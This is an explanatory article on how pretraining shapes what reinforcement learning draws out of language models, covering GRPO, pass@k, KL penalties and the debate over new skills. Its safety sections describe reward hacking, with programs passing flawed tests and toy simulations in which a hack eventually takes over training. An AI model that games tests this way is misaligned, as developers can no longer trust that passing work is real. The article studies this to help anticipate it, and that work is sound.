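# How pretraining shapes which behaviours reinforcement learning draws out of language models

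## What does it mean for reinforcement learning to draw out a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model in stages. In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages, the model writes answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because only answers the model writes can be scored, habits from earlier training influence the results of reinforcement learning. Researchers have argued about the extent of that influence since early 2025. Some hold that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent, and others that it can build skills the model lacked. They disagree partly because they use the word "new" to mean different things.

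### From raw text to reward

The Olmo 3 model family is a convenient example of the stages of training because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. During this stage, a model learns language, facts and the many ways people write out an argument or a calculation. It does not yet reliably answer questions, and may instead continue the text, perhaps with another question.

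Midtraining keeps the same prediction task as pretraining but changes the data. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a shorter stretch of training on long documents. The developers also included instructions and "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning) to prepare the model for later training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that is smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training.

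A base model is a language model after pretraining on text and before any training to follow instructions or earn reward. In practice, developers apply the label after midtraining, so a base model may already have seen a lot of worked reasoning, which matters for almost every experiment on the subject.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. After SFT, the model answers prompts in a certain format and at a certain length. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 then goes through preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning. Some runs skip these steps and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model. A run's starting model is the model as it is when that run begins, whether base or already fine-tuned.

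Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, against 5.93 trillion for pretraining, a ratio of about 1 to 130. At the largest companies, however, post-training now uses more computing power than pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. If reinforcement learning only made existing behaviours more frequent, these companies would be spending a lot of money for that effect, though it could still be worth it.

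### One prompt through a training step

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025, is the best-known case of reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the settings of the training run.

During training, a model might receive a prompt that asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers and write sixteen separate answers. Each answer is a rollout, one complete response sampled from the model. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Some use the rule that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n* squared. Others add the numbers in pairs, and several make a mistake and end with 9,900. A short program extracts each final answer and returns 1 if it matches the stored answer, 10,000, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning that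 scores only the final result is called outcome-based. When a program does the checking, researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, scores each rollout against the average of its group. If four of the sixteen rollouts in a group are right, those four score above average and the other twelve below. The update then shifts the network's weights to make the tokens of the four slightly more probable and those of the twelve slightly less. Each step of the R1-Zero run covered 32 questions, or 512 rollouts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts.

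The program never looks at the reasoning. A rollout that reaches 10,000 through two errors that cancel out gets the same credit as a clean derivation, and so does any mannerism that happens to be in the text. (DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, but that too concerns only layout.)

If all sixteen rollouts fail, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, conclude that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never samples a correct answer. This is true for a single prompt in isolation. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so progress on easier questions can raise its chance of success on a harder one until it samples a correct rollout. Much of the argument that reinforcement learning can teach new skills depends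 on this effect.

### The prior, and how to measure it

A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different responses and behaviours before any reinforcement learning. The prior depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same five benchmarks with different prompt formats. It averaged 38.2% with the bare question and 0.0% with the template that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. Anyone who measures a base model with the wrong prompt format, and then trains it, will credit reinforcement learning with skills the model already had.

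Nobody can read the whole prior off a model, since the number of possible responses is astronomical. Researchers sample instead, and the usual summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard by using it to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. The paper shows three problems that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on each try. With sixteen tries, Codex has about a 95% chance of solving the middle problem at least once and about an 8% chance of solving the hardest. With a thousand tries, it is nearly certain to solve even the hardest. Across all 164 problems in the set, Codex solved 28.8% with one try each and 70.2% with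 a hundred.

In practice *p* is unknown, and putting a measured success rate into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore draw *n* samples, more than they need, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the pile are all wrong. With one correct answer among 200 samples, the estimate for pass@100 is 50%, because the single success is as likely as not to land in any given hundred. The simple formula would have given 39%.

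For training, the relevant value of *k* is the group size. At *k* = 16, pass@k is the chance that a group of sixteen rollouts contains at least one correct rollout to reinforce. R1-Zero was trained for only 1.6 passes through its questions, so most questions with a success rate of 0.005 would never have produced a correct rollout if that rate had not changed.

The pass@k measure has a weakness in mathematics, where a model can guess the answer. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would reach a pass@1000 of about 63%. Guessing is much less likely to succeed in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests.

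### How R1-Zero started the argument

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. Its post-training included no examples of how to reason, but its answers grew longer and it began to check its own work. Guo and colleagues highlight an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often as it went back over a step. They present this as self-evolution, in which a model given the right incentives develops the strategies by itself.

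Objections came within months. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait". *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that models can correct themselves during pretraining if a tester gives them a faulty chain of reasoning followed by "Wait,". DeepSeek concedes much of the point in its appendix. Some web pages in the pretraining data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. The data also held a large amount of worked reasoning, which let the base model produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from.

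In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often "wait" appeared at each stage of Olmo 3's training. The rate was 0.04 per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 after midtraining, the stage that included thinking traces. Reinforcement learning from the finished base model then raised it from about 5 to nearly 13. In 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that lacked the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word stayed practically absent in 17 of them.

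That is strong evidence that R1-Zero's best-known behaviour, its frequent use of "wait", came from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because those 17 runs improved a great deal without the word, so training must have changed something else. Pretraining also doesn't determine the outcome alone. When Kou and colleagues applied a plain version of GRPO to the same Olmo 3 base model, "wait" did not become more frequent.

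### Three things "new" can mean

A response may seem new only because the starting model rarely gave it. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.005 to 0.9, the ability may look new to a user who asks once, even though a thousand samples from the starting model would be expected to include about five successes. Raising the probability of a behaviour that the starting model already shows at some measurable rate is called amplification. Olmo 3's increased use of the word "wait" is a clear example.

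A behaviour can be a new combination of familiar steps. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations and then tested them on problems with up to twenty. The longer problems use the same operations in a longer chain. The models occasionally solved problems with eleven to fourteen operations when given 128 tries, but almost never solved those with fifteen or more. Success becomes rarer as chains grow because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete ten steps about once in a thousand samples, and thirty steps about once in a billion.

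In the strongest sense, a new skill is one that no feasible amount of sampling from the starting model would reveal. The word "feasible" is necessary because a language model gives every string of tokens some tiny probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training finds no fundamentally new reasoning, but they acknowledge that even random tokens would hit on a correct solution given an astronomically large number of samples. The line between a rare response and a new skill therefore depends on the sampling budget, and a chain of thirty familiar steps can count as a new skill if it is too rare to turn up within that budget.

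Evidence for this strongest kind is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a fair number of the problems a base model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable during training. The paper describes these problems as ones the base model cannot reach at all, which goes too far. A problem with a true success rate of one in a thousand will produce 256 straight failures about 77% of the time, and the untrained model would solve some of these problems if given another 256 tries. The paper also reports that training on the hardest prompts alone raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks as a whole, which luck in resampling cannot explain.

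Much of the dispute looks different once these meanings are separated. R1-Zero came to check its work far more often than its base model, which already did so occasionally. Yue and colleagues compare base and trained models at large *k*, so they are denying the strongest meaning, not amplification. Zhang and colleagues think the two camps do not really conflict. In their experiments, training extended what a model could do when the practice problems were just beyond its competence, and only sharpened existing abilities when the problems were familiar. Not everyone considers the matter settled, and as late as November 2026, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) set out to reconcile findings that still conflicted.

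### Why it matters for safety

Suppose a programming task has flawed tests, so a program can pass them without doing the job. A rollout that exploits the flaw earns the same reward of 1 as a real solution, and the update favours both. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a high score, instead of doing the intended task, is called reward hacking. If training mostly amplifies behaviours the model already shows, a developer could roughly predict which hacks will emerge by sampling the model before training and counting how often it tries them. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, reports that in experiments with deliberately hidden rewards, these starting frequencies often predict which hacks emerge.

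How much testers can learn by examining a pretrained model depends again on the kind of novelty. Enough sampling will find a rare response. To anticipate a new combination, testers would have to look for its parts and guess how they might fit together. The samples would contain no trace of a skill that no feasible amount of sampling could produce.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* argues that if hacks are so rare that a whole run would probably not contain one, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that hacks. It adds that the rate of hacking is hard to establish, because countless different texts can amount to a hack and the most likely one may be something nobody thought to look for. Rare behaviours are also easy to miss in testing. One that appears once in 100,000 rollouts would turn up about fifty times in a run the size of R1-Zero's, even if training never made it more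 common, but a check of 10,000 samples beforehand would miss it nine times out of ten.

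## Why does the training update favour what a model already does?

Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only when it appears in a rollout, so a common behaviour gets more chances to be rewarded than a rare one. Several research groups have worked out the consequences in toy models with a handful of possible responses and a simple prior. Some of the predictions also hold in small language models.

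### Three behaviours and one update

Suppose a model can respond to a mathematics question in three ways. It solves the problem by algebra with probability 0.10, solves it with a diagram with probability 0.05, and fails with probability 0.85. Each behaviour *i* has a score *z_i*, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

*p_i* = exp(*z_i*) / [exp(*z_1*) + exp(*z_2*) + exp(*z_3*)]

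Researchers call such a set of probabilities a policy. Training adjusts the logits to raise the average reward *r̄*, the sum of each behaviour's reward times its probability.

If *z_i* rises by a tiny amount ε, the top of the fraction grows by a share ε and the bottom by a share ε*p_i*. The probability *p_i* therefore rises by ε*p_i*(1 − *p_i*), while every other probability *p_j* falls by ε*p_i* *p_j*. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the slope of the average reward:

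∂*r̄*/∂*z_i* = *p_i*(*r_i* − *r̄*)

The term in brackets is the behaviour's advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Each training step changes the behaviour's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage.

In the example, either kind of solution gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0. The average reward is 0.15, so both solutions have an advantage of 0.85. The push on the logit is 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 for algebra and 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425 for diagrams. Algebra's logit rises twice as fast, although both methods get the same reward.

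The gap then reinforces itself. When half of all responses are correct, algebra accounts for 38% and diagrams for 12%, a ratio of about 3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. When 99% are correct, algebra is at nearly 95% and diagrams have fallen back to about 4%, slightly less than before training, even though every diagram solution earned full marks.

The update depends on how probable a behaviour already is, because one that comes up twice as often gets reinforced twice as often. Nothing in the reward itself favours algebra. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same feedback loop and propose to cancel it by dividing each reward by the share of rollouts in its group that reached the same outcome. On a test grid with several equally good end points, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, while the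 modified version spread it across all of them. This works when a program can tell which rollouts reached the same outcome, which is harder with essays or proofs.

### Groups that teach nothing

In a real run nobody can calculate the average reward exactly, so the algorithm estimates it from rollouts. GRPO gives rollout *i* the advantage

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

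and applies it to every token of that rollout. In a group of sixteen with four correct answers, each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. With a single correct answer in the group, the lone success gets about +3.9. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes a success on a hard question count for more than a success on an easy one. It does nothing for the diagrams in the example above. Two correct rollouts in the same group get the same advantage however they reached the answer, and the more common method still collects more of them.

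When all sixteen answers in a group are correct, or all sixteen are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. On a question that the model solves 1% of the time, all sixteen rollouts fail with probability 0.99^16, or about 85%, so only about 15% of groups contain a success. A batch of 32 such questions would yield about five useful groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, only one group in 63 would be useful.

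Some developers discard the uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, describes a run that kept only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This avoids wasted updates, but generating the discarded answers still takes compute. At a 1% success rate, the model must generate nearly seven groups on average, or more than a hundred answers, for each group that is kept.

A starting model with a good average score can still produce many uniform groups if it gives nearly the same answer every time. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu trained two coding models with increasing amounts of SFT, then ran GRPO from each stage. They estimated that, with groups of eight, the learning signal vanishes when the success rate falls below about 8%. The later Qwen versions fell below this threshold, and their best pass@10 during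 GRPO dropped from 0.81 to 0.48 as the amount of SFT grew. The versions with the highest single-try scores before reinforcement learning tended to end up worst. All the DeepSeek versions stayed well above the threshold and improved. Picking the starting model with the best test score can therefore be a mistake, because reinforcement learning needs variation to select from.

GRPO can also hold back rare behaviour because, to keep training stable, it stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio within a batch. With a limit of 20%, this happens after a gain of only 0.002 for a token with probability 0.01, compared with 0.1 for a token with probability 0.5. *AgentMath* (2025) uses a looser upper limit, a technique called Clip-Higher, so that the model can learn unlikely tokens faster.

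Developers can also make rare successes more common by giving the model hints during training. Kim and Barke (2026) show in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* that this changes which successes the model learns from. For example, if a model gives one correct answer 1% of the time and another 4% of the time, a hint might change those rates to 10% and 2%. The total success rate rises from 5% to 12%, but unless the algorithm corrects for the hint, the update treats the first answer as if it earned 20 times the reward of the second. They think this can sometimes help. When they trained a small Qwen model on hard mathematics, its few successes were concentrated on a few problems, and ordinary training collapsed towards those. Hints exposed the model to a wider range of successes and delayed or prevented the collapse.

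### Penalising distance from the starting model

In many runs, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

where π is the policy in training, π0 is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. It is the average of log(π/π0) over responses sampled from π.

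Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty does to the best possible policy, which is

π\*(*x*) = π0(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

Here *x* is a response and *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the proof, which takes a few lines. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives log π = log π0 + *r*/β + a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the reward as evidence, and the trained model as the updated belief.

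With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the weight of each correct behaviour in the earlier example by exp(5), or about 148. After rescaling, algebra has a probability of 64%, diagrams 32% and failure 4%. The two methods keep their original ratio of 2 to 1, as they would at any value of β, because both weights grow by the same factor. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that weakening the penalty does not help a rare correct answer catch up with a common one. They also point out that when β is low, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, if one response scores 0.01 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000.

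Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, with a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out as the penalty weight β shrinks towards zero. Real training may not get there. A model that repeats one correct answer earns the same reward as a model that gives a variety of them. A network usually can't represent the filtered model exactly, so training can only approximate it, and under a weak penalty the approximation that scores best is the one that is right most often. In a toy case with three correct answers, Dymetman compares a policy that is right 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered model's mix of answers with one that is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher when the penalty is weak enough.

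The formula also suggests that a KL penalty does little to suppress a rare behaviour that receives a high reward. At β = 0.04, a reward of 1 instead of 0 multiplies a behaviour's weight by about 72 billion. A behaviour with a starting probability of one in a million would still dominate the optimal policy if the alternatives received zero reward. In practice, it may stay rare because training never samples it.

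Many recent runs have no such penalty. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* both omit it to encourage exploration. DeepSeek kept a penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version, because a model can drift far from its starting point over thousands of steps, according to the supplement to its Nature article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The penalty then limits how far the model moves between replacements, but no longer keeps it close to the original model.

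Experiments on whether the penalty preserves variety have had mixed results. Staying close to the starting model helps when that model is good at the task, but otherwise it mostly preserves mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses a small Qwen model to compare six penalty strengths (values of β) with a method that instead rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On a meal-planning task, where the starting model already gave varied answers, the strongest penalty preserved more diversity than rehearsal did and had a slightly higher pass@8. On a mathematics task, pass@8 was only 0.21 with the same penalty, compared with 0.82 with rehearsal.

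### Mixtures of policies

The same arithmetic applies to the characters a model can write as, not only to single answers. A language model can write as many different characters, and some researchers think of a pretrained model as a mixture of them. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem based on this idea. Their idealised model picks one of *N* fixed policies at random, with weights set by a softmax, and then responds as that policy would. Training changes only the weights. The push on a policy's logit is its weight times its advantage, which is now calculated from the policy's average reward over all the training prompts.

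They prove that when training proceeds in infinitely small steps, the probability of every policy with less than the best available average reward shrinks toward zero. If at least one such policy exists and two others tie for the best average, the one that starts out more likely pulls further ahead of the other throughout training.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader of such a tie eventually takes all the probability, but in their model it does. The pushes on the logits always add up to zero, so as the losing policies' logits fall without limit, at least one winner's logit must rise without limit. Their proof also shows that exp(−*z*) differs between any two tied policies by a constant amount. As the leader's value shrinks towards zero, the other's therefore approaches a positive number, and its logit levels off. The process is slow because the pushes weaken as failures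 disappear, so a run of ordinary length may stop long before the process is complete.

The leader's advantage also depends on the update rule. Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the collapse as independent of the optimisation algorithm. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that tied policies keep their original ratio forever under the natural gradient, a rule that measures step size by the change in probabilities rather than in logits. Lower-reward policies still die out under this rule, so the theorem's first claim holds more generally than its second.

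To test the idea on a real network, the researchers built a mixture into Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice science question. SFT on 1,500 transcripts taught the model to play two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Each response opens with the character's name, which identifies the active policy. After SFT, the model chose each name about half the time.

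The researchers then ran GRPO on A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to 0 on B questions, even though the two sets contained the same questions. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The model retained its scientific knowledge throughout. It had scored 0.65 on the questions before any of this training, so reinforcement learning on A mostly restored an ability that the SFT had hidden half the time.

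(If Alice's share doubles, accuracy on A should double too, and 0.63 falls short of that. The researchers trace the gap to their test, which always took the model's likeliest token and so exaggerated small imbalances in the starting mixture. In a preliminary check with ordinary random sampling, accuracy went from 0.30 to 0.60.)

The pattern held in a Qwen model, a Llama model and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and accuracy on the held-out label fell to zero each time. It mostly held in a harder version without names, where one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The researchers rewarded only correct answers on B questions, which the Chinese-reasoning policy answered. On A questions, the share of responses with Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy dropped from 55% to 11%. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 did not prevent the switch.

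These results support the claim that lower-reward policies die out. They are weaker evidence about ties, because Alice and Bob never earn the same reward on the same label. Another experiment does include a tie. Its labels were years, and three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The SFT data contained these policies in the proportions 80, 15 and 5. On questions labelled 2025, the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward, and the 2025 policy starts about three times as common. After training on that label, the 2025 policy accounted for 81% of responses, leaving at most 19% for the 2026 policy. The resulting ratio of at least 4 to 1 fits the theorem, though the change is small and the researchers did not set out to test ties.

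A second round of training, on questions labelled 2026, then raised the 2026 policy to 96%. This policy was still present as a minority after the first round, and it became dominant as soon as the reward distinguished it from the competing policy. A developer who sees only the dominant behaviour after one round could easily miss what the next round will draw out.

In all of these experiments, the researchers installed the mixtures themselves and used prompts with conspicuous labels. They describe the setting as artificial, and found it hard to make several aspects more realistic at once. These experiments don't show whether an ordinary pretrained model behaves like a mixture of a few stable policies.

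### When the hack pays more

The prior matters most when two behaviours earn the same reward. If one earns more, the reward works against any head start the other has. The research group Geodesic, which studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, simulated this second case with a toy example of reward hacking. The model can fail, work honestly or hack. Failure earns 0, and honest work earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks. The hack always works and earns 1.0.

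Suppose the model starts with honest work at 10%, the hack at 1% and failure at 89%, so the average reward is 0.09. Honest work gets a push of 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.09) = 0.071, and the hack gets 0.01 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.0091. Honest behaviour therefore grows almost eight times as fast at first, and a developer who stopped training at this stage would have an honest model.

Honest work loses its advantage as failures disappear. If honest work has reached 98.9%, with the hack still at 1% and failure at 0.1%, the average reward is just over 0.801. That is more than the reward for honest work, so its advantage is now negative. The hack still has an advantage of about 0.2 and begins to spread. In Geodesic's exact simulations, a model that started with few hacks learned honest work first, but with enough further training it always reached the hack, as the theorem about mixtures requires.

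The length of the delay matters because training runs are finite. Once failures are gone, the share of hacks *h* in this model grows at a rate of about 0.4*h*² while *h* is small. Hacks take about 270 units of training time to reach half of all responses from a start of 1%, and almost ten times as long, about 2,530 units, from a start of 0.1%. Under the natural gradient, the share would grow exponentially, and the same reduction in its starting value would lengthen the delay only from about 23 units to 35. The algorithms that developers use on language models match neither rule exactly, so developers can't use the toy model to predict how much longer a better starting model would delay the hack.

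Geodesic also ran the simulation with a limited number of rollouts per step, as in real training. Chance in the first few groups of rollouts then had a large effect on where runs from the same starting point ended up. Small groups and large steps made the outcomes vary more. Some starting points that looked safe in the exact calculation led to hacking in a fraction of runs, because the model happened to sample a hack early and the update made further hacks more likely. A single run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a starting model is safe.

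### Outside the toy models

Geodesic states that its simulations do not prove anything about language models. They contain a single task, so they can't represent how training a language model on one task can change its behaviour on others. The Alice and Bob experiment shows how drastic this can be, since training on A questions wiped out correct answers to B questions, which never appeared in the run. Transfer can also be helpful, and a hack that earns reward on one task may become less common because honest work earns reward on a hundred others.

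The behaviours in the toy models also never improve. Honest work earns 0.8 throughout, whereas a real model may get better at the job as it trains. If its honest success rate rose to 95%, the hack's edge would shrink from 0.2 to 0.05, and the hack would take about four times as long to take over. If the model solved every task honestly, the two behaviours would earn the same, and the more common one would have the advantage. Hacks can also improve with practice, so improvement could favour either behaviour.

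The biggest simplification in the toy models is their fixed list of behaviours. A behaviour with zero probability gets no push from the update, so it never appears. But a language model can combine familiar steps into longer chains. If training on easier problems raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 90%, a thirty-step chain that used to succeed once in a billion tries will succeed about 4% of the time. About half of all groups of sixteen attempts would then contain a success, on a problem the model had never been rewarded on.

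## Do trained models solve problems that their base models cannot?

In principle, training on easier problems can teach a model a long chain of steps that it almost never completed before. To test whether real training runs do this, researchers give a base model and its trained version the same problems and let each try hundreds or thousands of times. Yue and colleagues published the best-known comparison in April 2025, and it was a Best Paper Runner-up at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They found that, given enough tries, the base model usually solved more problems than the trained one.

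### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other groups had trained using GRPO or close variants. One variant, DAPO, discards groups of rollouts that all earn the same reward. The six test sets ranged from school word problems to the 2024 AIME. Both models in each pair used the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger test sets and 1,024 on two small competition sets, AIME and AMC. The study also compared models on programming and on mathematics with pictures, but the starting models for those tests had already been fine-tuned.

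The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of tries. On AIME, one trained model lost an initial lead of nearly 30 points. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 tries.

A model can improve on average and still lose the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 60% on A and lowers it to zero on B, so average pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%. With 100 tries, the base model solves each problem with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. The trained model is practically certain to solve A but never solves B, so its pass@100 is 50%. The base model has the higher pass@k from 14 tries onwards.

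The loss of solvable problems can grow as training continues. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems for 450 steps. On 821 similar held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%, a loss of about 43 problems. Five other algorithms gave similar results in shorter runs. The highest pass@1 among them was 28.1%, 41 points below the base model's pass@256.

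The curves do not always cross. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models trained with each of the six algorithms solved between one and six more problems than the base model, which had a pass@256 of 96.2%, when given the same 256 attempts.

Trained models give less varied answers, which might explain why extra tries help them less. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its output was as random as the base model's. This helped a little but did not close the gap. Adding a weak KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

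The researchers also listed which problems each model solved, because averages can hide these differences. On AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model failed on four that its base model solved and solved one that its base model did not.

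They then checked whether the trained model's reasoning was already likely under the base model. For this they used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

One study picked two AIME problems at random, sampled 16 responses to each from both the base model and the trained model, and calculated the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's responses, so they resembled what the base model was most likely to write.

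This fits amplification, but two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a necessary step that the base model rarely takes. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model picks once in a thousand tries, that token raises the perplexity by only 0.7%, but the base model finds the solution a thousand times less often than if it always picked that token.

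### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes, and partial knowledge makes them more likely. A model that can narrow an AIME answer down to a hundred equally plausible numbers is almost certain to guess the right one in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models' scores are inflated by correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. One of their examples is an AIME problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and put its centre in the wrong place, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

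Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a try as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. It uses the pass@k formula, but *c* is now the number of tries that pass both checks. Reading so many solutions by hand was impractical, so they used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each one three times.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, giving each model up to 1,024 tries per problem. On ordinary pass@k, which checks only the final answer, the base model caught up with the trained model and in places overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model stayed well ahead at every *k* on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training cutoff. Training made less difference on MATH500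 and AMC, because the base model found sound solutions within a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose one rollout in five reasons soundly, sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Under GRPO, sound rollouts get an average advantage of about +1.5 and faulty ones about −0.4, so sound reasoning becomes more common. This explanation supports amplification, since it requires the model to already produce some sound rollouts. However, faulty rollouts that happen to reach the right answer are rewarded too. After 180 steps of a training run by Wen and colleagues, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still came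 with flawed reasoning.

The AI judge is a weak point in this experiment. Its prompt lists missing steps and incomplete justification as faults, so it may reject terse but correct solutions, which would lower the score of a base model that writes less thoroughly. Judging each solution three times reduces random errors, but the judge is likely to repeat some of its mistakes.

Yue and colleagues had already checked whether correct answers came from guessing. For each model, they took the problems it solved, but in fewer than 5% of attempts, and read every solution that reached the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model sometimes got right without any reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution for five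 of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

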